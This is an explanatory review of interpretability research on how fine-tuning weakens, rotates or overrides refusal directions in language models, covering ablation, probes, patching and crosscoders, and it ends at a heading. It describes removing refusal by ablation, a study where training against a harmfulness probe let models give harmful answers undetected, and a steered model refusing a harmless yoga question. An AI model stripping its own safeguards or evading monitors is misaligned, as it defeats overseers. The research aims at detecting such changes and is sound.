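# How fine-tuning changes a language model's internal representations of new abilities and of refusal

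## What it means for fine-tuning to strengthen or weaken a direction

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. Large language models produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) after another. Developers fine-tune them to improve their performance on particular tasks, such as answering medical questions or writing code in a certain style. Most widely used models also refuse some requests, including requests for help with fraud or malware. Fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose can unintentionally make a model refuse fewer of these requests, even when the training data contains nothing harmful.

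A natural guess is that training strengthens the internal signals behind a new ability and weakens the ones behind refusal. Researchers can check this guess in open models, whose weights anyone can download, by recording a model's internal activity before and after training. They first need to define what an internal signal is and what it means for one to get stronger or weaker.

### From base model to chat model and beyond

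A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse them. All later training is called post-training, and *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, lists three usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate well-written answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, sorts these methods by whether they teach form, taste or judgement. Training for taste uses a learned judge, while training for judgement uses a program, such as a unit test that the model's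 code has to pass.

The result is a chat model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Later fine-tuning is further training of such a model, often by someone other than the original developer. It can use the same algorithms as the original training. For example, a company that trains a chat model on its own support transcripts is doing supervised fine-tuning, as the developer did.

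Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so much later fine-tuning uses a shortcut. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left each original weight matrix W₀ alone and learned a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and k columns, A has k rows and n columns, and k is far smaller than m or n. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a k of one or two could be enough, where the full rank was 12,288. For any input, the correction can change the matrix's output only within the space spanned by B's k columns, although later layers may carry the change into other directions.

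### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and for each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that each layer can use and change. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021) call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since the layers exchange information through it and it does no processing itself. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

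Each layer adds to the stream twice. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) works on each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing x for the vector that enters the layer:

x(middle) = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next) = x(middle) + MLP(x(middle))

The vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Information therefore stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. So a refusal signal may look weak near the end of the stack because early layers add less of it or because a later layer removes it.

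The individual entries of the vector mean little, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust all the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves the same way. This is one reason to look at directions in the space instead of individual entries.

### Concepts as directions

The best-known example of a direction comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle, and other models place numbers on a spiral when they add. Many cases support the weak version,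 including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal.

How accurately a classifier can read a concept from a model depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model of the board game Othello. Classifiers were 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white stone. Accuracy rose to 99% when the stones were instead classified as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place inside it, the definition of the concept and the test data. Fine-tuning produces a different model, so an experiment has to establish whether that model still has the same direction.

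The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. To find one for refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the fixed template tokens that follow the instruction, just before the model answers. At a given layer and token, the refusal direction is

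r = (mean of x over harmful prompts) − (mean of x over harmless prompts)

They computed this vector for every layer and each of those token positions, then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts while disturbing other behaviour least. The vector's orientation represents how the two groups differ, and its length is how far apart they lie. Dividing the vector r by its length gives a unit vector r̂, and the dot product r̂ · x measures how strongly a prompt activates the direction.

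To illustrate what "weaker" might mean, suppose that in a chat model harmful prompts average 10 along r̂ and harmless prompts average 2, a gap of 8. If fine-tuning lowers the averages to 5 and 1 without changing the direction's orientation, the gap halves, and it is fair to call the direction weaker. The gap would also halve if harmful prompts stayed at 10 and harmless ones rose to 6, but harmful prompts would then activate the direction as much as before. Or both averages might stay the same while the model stops refusing because later layers respond less to the signal.

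Amplification means an existing direction becomes larger, is active more often, or has more effect on the output. Attenuation means a direction keeps its orientation but becomes smaller or has less effect. Other changes can produce the same behavior. The direction may have rotated, so that the old r̂ no longer lines up with the one the model uses. A competing signal may decide the output while the refusal signal is still present (override), or the information may no longer exist in any form the model can use (removal).

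### How researchers measure a direction

A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. If a probe can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, the activations contain that information, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) that the model does not necessarily use it.

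Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, x′ = x + αr̂, to test how it affects behaviour. The strength α has no common scale across models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used 100 on Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 on Llama 3 8B, which is a good reason not to compare raw vector lengths between model families.

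Directional ablation goes the other way and tests whether a behaviour depends on a direction. It subtracts the component of the activations that lies along the direction and leaves the rest:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

If r̂ points along the first axis, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). We then measure how far the refusal rate falls. A large fall means that refusal depended on this direction, while a small one means that it did not, or that the model can also produce refusals in another way.

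Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to find which parts of the network determine an output. The two runs can come from different models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) copied activations between base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as the models judged whether simple statements were true. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones alongside them.

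All these methods need someone to choose a concept first. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time, out of a dictionary that typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and a is the list of feature strengths. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, and researchers name it by looking at what activates it. The rebuilding is never perfect, and Zhang and colleagues caution that small errors can add up to behaviour the original model would not show.

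### The finding that one direction controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues tested their refusal direction on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction at every layer and token lowered refusal rates, and a separate classifier classified many of the answers as unsafe. Adding the direction raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

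Removing the direction hardly changed the models' abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 91.2% on a set of school mathematics problems before the removal and 90.8% after. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where scores fell by a point or more in the largest model of every family. Its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

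A single direction accounted for refusal more completely in some models than in others. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in a standard benchmark, but to only 22.6% when it also had its default system prompt, a standing instruction that for Llama 2 includes safety guidelines. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 74.8% without its system prompt and 79.2% with it. In Llama 2, something besides the removed direction could still produce safe behaviour. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and leave open what the direction means. It might represent "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal.

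Later work disputes that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, and Joad and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of refusal. "The refusal direction" is still a useful measure, but a change along it may not account for the whole change in refusal.

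### The finding that harmless data can lower refusal

The other half of the puzzle is about behaviour, and it is older. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after, they put 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories to each model and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies with the worst score. They kept the system prompt the same for each comparison, so it cannot explain the difference. One pass through the data was enough:

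| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Explicitly harmful data did far more damage, with 100 examples raising the two models' rates of fully harmful replies to 91.8% and 80.0%. Still, going from almost never giving a fully harmful reply to giving one time in six is a large change, and the model's owner might not notice it. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of refusal worse. The loss also varied by category, and refusal was consistently among the weaker for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

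More passes through the data did not always raise the harmfulness rate further. Qi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which makes a model worse at answering harmful requests along with everything else. The harmfulness rate therefore depends on both a model's willingness to answer and its ability to do so, as does the attack success rate that later papers report (the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully). Either rate can rise because refusal has weakened or stall because the model has become less able.

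They suggested two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training, as networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training for one reduces the other. Their experiments measured only outputs, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Three claims in one

The guess about signals going up and down contains three separate claims:

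- (a) Training amplifies directions tied to new abilities.
- (b) It weakens the directions that govern refusal.
- (c) The two changes are linked.

Claim (a) can be false even when the training succeeds. The model might acquire a direction it never had, or learn something that no single direction captures, as with the circle of weekdays. The table above doesn't prove claim (b) either. Refusal fell, but the percentages would be the same if the direction had rotated, or if a stronger push towards compliance now overrode it.

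Claim (c) is the hardest to pin down, because "linked" could mean only that one training run both amplifies an ability and weakens refusal. The more interesting claim is that one change causes the other, or that both are the same change to the weights, so that no one could have the ability and keep the refusal. The two suggested causes have different implications. If the model forgets, almost any large enough update might weaken refusal, whether or not it taught the model anything. If helpfulness competes with harmlessness, gaining the ability requires losing some refusal. Benchmark scores stayed steady in Arditi and colleagues' experiment, which shows that refusal can be removed while abilities remain. This counts against the idea that the two share all their mechanisms, but it leaves open whether an ability can grow without weakening refusal.

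All three claims also need a starting point for comparison, and for refusal that choice reverses the answer. Post-training a base model into a chat model increases refusal, while later fine-tuning of the chat model often reduces it. Du and colleagues studied the first stage in models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They found that post-training left the truthfulness direction much the same but changed the refusal direction. A refusal direction from the post-trained model worked in the base model, but one from the base model had little effect in the post-trained model. Comparing a base model directly with a chat model that has been fine-tuned further combines the two stages, so two large changes in opposite directions may appear as one small change.

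## Tests that tell a weakened direction from a rotated, overridden or removed one

When a model refuses less after fine-tuning, most of the usual measurements give similar results for several possible causes. A made-up two-dimensional example makes the differences easier to see.

### Six outcomes in two dimensions

Before training, harmful prompts have an average activation of (4, 1) and harmless prompts average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), so the refusal direction r̂ points along the first axis. A probe with a threshold of 2.5 on that axis, halfway between the averages, separates the two groups. Training could then have any of these effects:

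- Amplification: the harmful average moves to (7, 1) and the harmless one stays put. The difference grows to (6, 0).
- Attenuation: the harmful average drops to (2.5, 1), which leaves a difference of (1.5, 0). It points the same way and is half as long.
- Rotation: the harmful average moves to (2.8, 3.4). The difference is now (1.8, 2.4), and its length is still √(1.8² + 2.4²) = 3. Its cosine with the old direction is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6. (A cosine of 1 means the same orientation and 0 means a right angle.)
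- Shift: both averages move by −2 along the first axis, to (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The difference is still (3, 0), but both groups now lie below 2.5, so the old probe classifies everything as harmless.
- Override: the averages stay where they were, and later layers still turn the refusal signal into a score of 6 for words that begin a refusal. Words that begin an answer used to score 4, so the model refused. Training raises their score to 7, and the model answers.
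- Removal: the harmful average moves to (1, 1), the same as the harmless one, and the difference is (0, 0).

Training can also combine these. A difference of (0.9, 1.2) would be both rotated and half as long.

Modified models that people share online show several of these patterns. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, compared 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The test used 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. Messenger divided the gap between the two groups by the spread within them, measuring everything along r̂:

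separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / pooled standard deviation

A Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal direction edited out had a separation of 3.3, compared with 5.7 in the original. Its direction had a cosine of 0.55 with the original direction, so it looked both weaker and rotated. A Gemma 2 9B with a similar edit kept nearly all its separation (4.5, down from 4.7), and its direction had an average cosine of 0.84 with the original across layers. DarkIdol, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, kept both its separation and its direction, but it complied with 97% of harmful requests, compared with 57% for the original.

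Messenger classifies the Gemma model as rotated and DarkIdol as changed only in its behaviour, which would fit an override. Both labels are tentative because Messenger did not intervene on the activations to find out which signals the models use, and 16 pairs of prompts give imprecise estimates. Even for the edited Llama, the 95% interval (1.8 to 5.3) overlaps with that of the original (4.0 to 10.3).

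### What each test can tell apart

The table shows each test's result in the example, assuming that prompts lie close to their group's average. Where cells in a row match, the test cannot tell those outcomes apart.

| Test | Amplified | Attenuated | Rotated | Shifted | Overridden | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference (was 3) | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cosine with the old direction | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
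| Harmful average along the old direction (was 4) | 7 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Gap along the old direction (was 3) | 6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Old probe with its old threshold | works | misses half the harmful prompts | barely works | finds nothing harmful | works | finds nothing harmful |
| Newly trained probe | works | works | works | works | works | fails |
| Ablating the model's current direction | refusal falls | remaining refusal falls | remaining refusal falls | remaining refusal falls | remaining refusal falls | nothing to ablate |
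| Restoring the old value along the old direction | refusal returns to its old level | refusal returns | refusal returns | refusal returns | no effect | refusal returns |
| Training on a few refusals | not needed | quick recovery | quick recovery | quick recovery | quick recovery | slow recovery |

The last three rows also assume that later layers respond to the first axis as they did before training. If those layers had adapted to the rotation, refusal might not have fallen.

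The six numbers in the third row all differ, but only because the example fixed them in advance. In a real model, a fall from 4 to somewhere between 2 and 3 could be attenuation, rotation or a shift. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a much larger fall in a model that takes spoken input. At layer 26, the projection onto a refusal direction was about 186 before fine-tuning. It fell to about 34 in one fine-tuned version, which answered 20% of harmful requests, and to about 8 in another, which answered 32%. The refusal signal along that direction clearly shrank, but calling this attenuation would also require knowing how the projections of harmless prompts changed and whether a newly extracted direction still points the same way.

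*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) distinguishes two ways to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. An anchored analysis keeps the old direction and measures how strongly the new activations line up with it. A comparative analysis extracts a new direction from the fine-tuned model and compares it with the old one. In the rotated case, the gap in an anchored analysis is 1.8 instead of 3, which looks like weakening. A comparative analysis of length alone shows no change, so recognising the rotation requires both the length and the cosine between the old and new directions.

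*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a clear case of a shift. The researchers trained a Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction and a Mistral 7B to lower the scores that a fixed harmfulness probe gave their answers. The probe's part of the training loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. The scores of harmful and harmless answers had both fallen, far enough to put the harmful ones below the threshold.

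A new probe on that Llama still reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 before training. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful example gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect a shift of all the scores together, but accuracy at the old threshold can. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that harmful fine-tuning can have a similar effect. An old probe kept most of its ranking ability, but its threshold often failed.

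In another version of the experiment, the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, yet new probes could still detect harmfulness. So a cosine near zero between the old and new directions does not show that the information is gone. This experiment trained the model directly against a probe, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do, so such clean shifts and large rotations may be less common elsewhere. A shift past a probe's threshold also may not affect refusal, because the model's later layers do not necessarily use the same threshold.

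### Intervening on the signal

Measurements of activations cannot detect an override in the example, because the activations have not changed at the layer where the researcher looks. One way to find it is to follow the scores for the next word. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. At each layer they calculated

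margin = highest score of a refusal word − highest score of a compliance word

In the example, the margin at the output falls from 6 − 4 = 2 to 6 − 7 = −1. The separate scores show that compliance rose from 4 to 7 while refusal stayed at 6, which is the pattern of an override. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the refusal score still rose through the later layers after fine-tuning but the compliance score rose higher. The logit lens is only a rough guide in early layers, because the output step was not trained to decode their activations.

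Ablation tests whether the remaining refusals depend on the direction. The researcher has to ablate the model's current direction, extracted after training. Suppose the direction has rotated and the later layers have adapted to the new direction. Ablating the old one would leave a difference of (0, 2.4), which is 80% of the full length, and the model could go on refusing. This would not show that refusal had stopped depending on a single direction.

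Patching between checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training) can test whether a change in activations caused a change in behaviour. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes experiments that put activations from an earlier checkpoint into a fine-tuned model. A safety-trained model complied with a harmful request when given activations from its base model. A model that had learned to give bad medical advice gave safe advice again when given activations from before that training. In both cases, the later layers could still process the older activations and did not restore what training had added. Repeating the patch at different layers shows how deep the training reached.

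Guo and colleagues express the effect of a patch as a share of the difference between the two models:

effect = (margin after patching − margin before patching) / (margin of the donor model − margin before patching)

If a patch from the original model raises the margin in the example from −1 to 1, its effect is (1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or two thirds. How to interpret the size of the effect depends on the layer. At the last layer, patching the whole vector nearly copies the donor's next word, since only some rescaling and the conversion into word scores remain. Guo and colleagues found their strongest effect there, but we would expect that almost regardless of what happened in earlier layers.

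Patching a whole vector has another drawback: it replaces the compliance signal along with the refusal signal. If the compliance signal arises before the patched layer, such a patch can restore refusal even in an override. A narrower patch changes only the component along the old refusal direction:

x′ = x + (r̂ · x_old − r̂ · x) r̂

Here x_old is the original model's activation for the same prompt. For the average harmful prompt in the example, this patch adds 1.5 in the attenuated case, 1.2 in the rotated case, 2 in the shifted case and 3 after removal. It adds nothing in the overridden case, because the component was already 4. If refusal returns, the missing component was enough to explain the loss. If refusal doesn't return, but patching in the whole vector does restore it, something outside that direction matters.

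Researchers cannot use patching to distinguish a weakened direction from a removed one, because the patch supplies the signal in both cases. Instead, they look at how quickly the behaviour returns with training. If a handful of examples restores refusal, the model probably still had most of what it needed to refuse. Ten examples were enough in Guo and colleagues' experiments on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

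*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) shows why it helps to run the training test as well as compare activations. The study suppressed one skill in a model that controls a robot. On inputs for that skill, the activations of the intact and altered models had an average similarity of 0.89, where 1 means identical. The paper reports this only as a sign that the skill might be hidden, because the study tested one skill in one run and had no baseline from mismatched inputs. The behavioural evidence came from how the robot relearned the skill.

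Quick recovery also needs a baseline, because a base model that has never refused anything may learn to refuse from the same ten examples. Fast recovery would then be weak evidence that refusal had survived in the fine-tuned model. The test also needs harmless prompts, because ten refusals might teach the model to refuse everything. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) recommends a similar check, based on a small artificial network in which restoring one saved output-layer bias partly brought back a suppressed feature. The same repair could fail if the internal representation had been free to change during training. The result of a recovery test therefore depends on which parts of the model were trainable, both when the behaviour disappeared and when the researcher tried to bring it back.

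### Common ways to misread a direction

Several experiments support the warning that a model may not use information that a probe can read. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3 14B often represented a concept's broader category in a linearly readable form, but changing the directions for that category had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. Two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did fairly well on both tests. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites older experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information that a probe had found. The probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much the model's performance then fell.

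In the experiments on safety layers by Lee and colleagues, base models that had never learned to refuse could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the chat models made from them. If this separation survives fine-tuning, it may therefore come from pre-training and have little to do with refusal. Messenger found instead that two Llama base models separated such prompts poorly. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference. Messenger's pairs had similar wording, whereas a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of about 0.84 on the prompts used by Lee and colleagues.

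The choice of layer and token also matters. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found weak separation at the first token of a prompt and much stronger separation at the last token or in the average over all tokens. They also warn that a peak in an early layer may reflect the format of the input rather than anything the model uses to refuse. Arditi and colleagues' search for the best direction could select a different layer when repeated after fine-tuning, and the comparison would then mix the effect of training with the effect of changing layers. Keeping the layer fixed avoids this but could miss a signal that has moved to another layer.

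Comparisons with a base model have a further problem, because chat models normally receive prompts inside a template with special tokens and base models do not. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) finds that subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's mixes the effect of this formatting with the effect of training. It therefore controls for the template and uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out, so if a shift moves both harmful and harmless prompts by −2, the difference is zero.

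Growth in the overall size of the activations can look like amplification. If training multiplies every activation in the example by 1.5, the averages become (6, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), and the difference between them grows from 3 to 4.5. But the spread within each group grows by the same factor, and most transformers rescale the vector before each layer uses it, so the model may behave as before. Dividing the difference by the spread, as Messenger does, corrects for this. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee and colleagues instead scaled every activation to the same length and confirmed that harmful and harmless prompts were still separated. Dividing by the spread can also mislead, because the result rises if the activations within each group become more alike while the difference between the averages stays the same. Reporting the difference and the spread separately is safer.

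Ratios become unreliable when few refusals are left. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measure the effect of ablation as

relative drop = 1 − (refusal rate after ablation / refusal rate before ablation)

After fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks, the Mistral 7B model refused only about 15% of harmful prompts. The relative drop in refusal after ablation was −0.29, meaning that ablation increased refusal. Because the starting rate was so low, this was a rise of only around 4 percentage points, or two or three of the 60 test prompts. Reporting the refusal rates before and after ablation would have made this clear.

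Finally, ablating one direction can fail to remove a behaviour that several directions carry. Suppose that, relative to harmless prompts, a model puts requests about weapons at (3, 0) and requests about fraud at (0, 3). The average difference points diagonally between them. Ablating that direction moves the fraud requests to (−1.5, 1.5), about 70% of their original distance from the harmless prompts, so the model might still refuse them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had a similar result with a Llama 3 8B trained on a mixture of ordinary tasks and refusals, where ablating the model's own refusal direction removed only 6% of its refusals. They point out that another layer or a different single direction could also explain this.

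The most effective direction to ablate also differs between models. In *Skin-Deep*, ablating the difference between the averages clearly reduced refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B and SOLAR 10.7B, while in Llama 3.1 8B the clearest reduction came from ablating the direction along which activations varied most. Ablating a random direction hardly changed refusal, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the reductions.

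To compare several directions at once, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri extend the cosine to a whole subspace:

drift = 1 − (sum of the singular values of B₀ᵀB₁) / k

The columns of B₀ and B₁ are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal directions before and after training. The singular values are the cosines between the best-matched directions of the two subspaces, so the drift is zero if the subspaces are the same. With a single direction and a positive cosine, the drift is 1 minus the cosine, or 0.4 in the rotated case. A drift of zero does not rule out a change, because harmful prompts could move from one direction to another within the same subspace.

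Changes of this kind can be hard to see when the overall geometry stays stable. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning left the raw activations largely unchanged but substantially changed which features a sparse autoencoder found in them. Researchers can look for these changes with methods such as crosscoders, which don't require them to choose a direction first.

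### What a sound study combines

A sound comparison uses the same prompts, template, layer and token in both models, and tests the direction on different prompts from those used to extract it. It includes the average harmful and harmless activations separately, along with the length of their difference, the spread, and the cosine between the two models' directions. To judge whether a cosine of, say, 0.9 indicates a rotation, the researcher can extract the direction twice from the original model, using a different half of the prompts each time. If those two directions also have a cosine of 0.9, the apparent rotation may be sampling error.

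If the direction has weakened, the difference should be shorter relative to the spread but point the same way, and restoring the lost component should bring back refusal. If the direction has been overridden, the refusal component should be intact, the narrow patch should have no effect, and compliance should overtake refusal in the scores. Ablating the current direction, with a random direction as a control, tests whether the measured signal is related to refusal at all.

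Removal is the hardest to establish because it rests on failing to find something. New probes, including nonlinear ones, would have to fail at every layer, and the model would have to relearn refusal about as slowly as one that had never learned it. Equal averages for the two groups are not enough, because the groups can still differ in a way that only a nonlinear probe detects.

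## Comparing two models without choosing a direction in advance

The tests described so far start from a chosen concept, such as refusal, so they cannot find a change that nobody thought to look for. Model diffing, the study of what changed inside a model between two stages of training, includes methods that don't require choosing a concept in advance. Researchers designed most of these methods to find what fine-tuning adds, and some are much worse at finding what it weakens or removes.

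### How a crosscoder works

The best-known of these methods is the crosscoder, which *SharedSAE* (2026) describes as the standard tool for model diffing. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2024 as an extension of the sparse autoencoder. A crosscoder learns a single list of features for both models, whereas training one autoencoder per model would leave researchers with two lists to match up.

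First, a base model and a chat model read the same text, and the researcher records their activations, h(base) and h(chat), at the same layer and token. An encoder uses both vectors to compute one strength for each feature j:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ(base) · h(base) + eⱼ(chat) · h(chat) + cⱼ)

Training sets the vectors e and the constant c. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and training also keeps the number of active features small. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared strengths:

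ĥ(base) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

ĥ(chat) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

On any token, a feature has the same strength in both models, but it can contribute a different vector to each. If only the chat model uses the feature, its base vector should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this by comparing the lengths of the two vectors:

Δⱼ = ½ × (1 + (‖dⱼ(chat)‖ − ‖dⱼ(base)‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

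A score of 1 means only the chat model uses the feature, 0 means only the base model does, and 0.5 means the feature's two vectors are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies features as chat-only at 0.9 or above, base-only at 0.1 or below, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. A "chat-only" feature can therefore have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

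The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows which changes this score can detect. Here, "base" means the model before training and "chat" means the model after it. Take a feature with a strength of 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and a vector of (3, 0) before training. Amplification lengthens the vector to (6, 0), which gives a score of 0.75. Attenuation shortens it to (1.5, 0), which gives 0.25. Both scores fall between the named categories, so counting only chat-only and base-only features would miss both changes. Removal gives 0. Rotation gives 0.5, the same score as no change, because the new vector is as long as the old one. A shift also gives 0.5, since the constant b can absorb a change that affects every prompt. An override gives 0.5 too, because it doesn't change the activations at this layer.

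Measuring the angle between a feature's two vectors would reveal the rotation. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) measures this angle and sorts shared features by whether they preserve, amplify, attenuate or redirect the base model's direction. Other studies replace the score with one model's share of the vectors' combined length, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends this measure to more than two models. If a vector shrinks by half, its share is 0.33 but its score on the original scale is 0.25, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

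### Why early crosscoders reported too many new features

The original crosscoder learned by minimising

reconstruction error + μ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

The second term is an L1 penalty, which keeps the features sparse by penalizing each active feature in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its vectors. Minder and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make a feature look new when the base model already has it.

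They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1, μ is 2, and the error is squared. If the feature really contributes a vector of length c, giving it a vector of length d adds (c − d)² + 2d to the loss. This is lowest when d = c − 1, or when d = 0 if c is below 1. A feature that contributes 5 in the chat model gets a chat vector of length 4. If it contributes 0.9 in the base model, it gets no base vector, and its score is 1. The reverse error matters for refusal, because a signal that fell from 5 to 0.9 during fine-tuning would look as if training had removed it.

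In latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature), the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature with a strength of 1 and a vector of length 3 for each model has a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same strength and vectors have a combined penalty of (3 + 0) + (0 + 3) = 6. The rebuilt activations are also identical, so the training loss is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in Gemma 2 2B, with a cosine above 0.9 between the chat-only and base-only vectors. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text.

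To detect false chat-only features, they developed latent scaling. It takes the feature's contribution to the chat model and finds the multiple of it, β, that best fits the base model's activations:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ(chat) − h(base)‖², summed over many tokens

The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives β(chat). The ratio ν = β(base) / β(chat) is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. Computing the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed shows which fault occurred. After complete shrinkage, the base model's signal is in the part the crosscoder missed, whereas after latent decoupling, other features have already reconstructed that signal.

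Latent scaling can also show that a signal is weaker in one model, but the ratio is ambiguous. In a simplified case where a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, Minder and colleagues show that

β = strength of the concept × probability that it is present when the feature is active

A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the concept is always present in the base model at half the strength, or that it is present at full strength half the time. "Attenuation" usually means only the first.

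To fix both faults, they keep the features sparse with a different method, called BatchTopK. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the n × k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes long vectors, so it doesn't push the crosscoder to shrink a useful base vector. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept in two, because that takes up two of the limited places when one shared feature would be enough.

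### What the corrected method found

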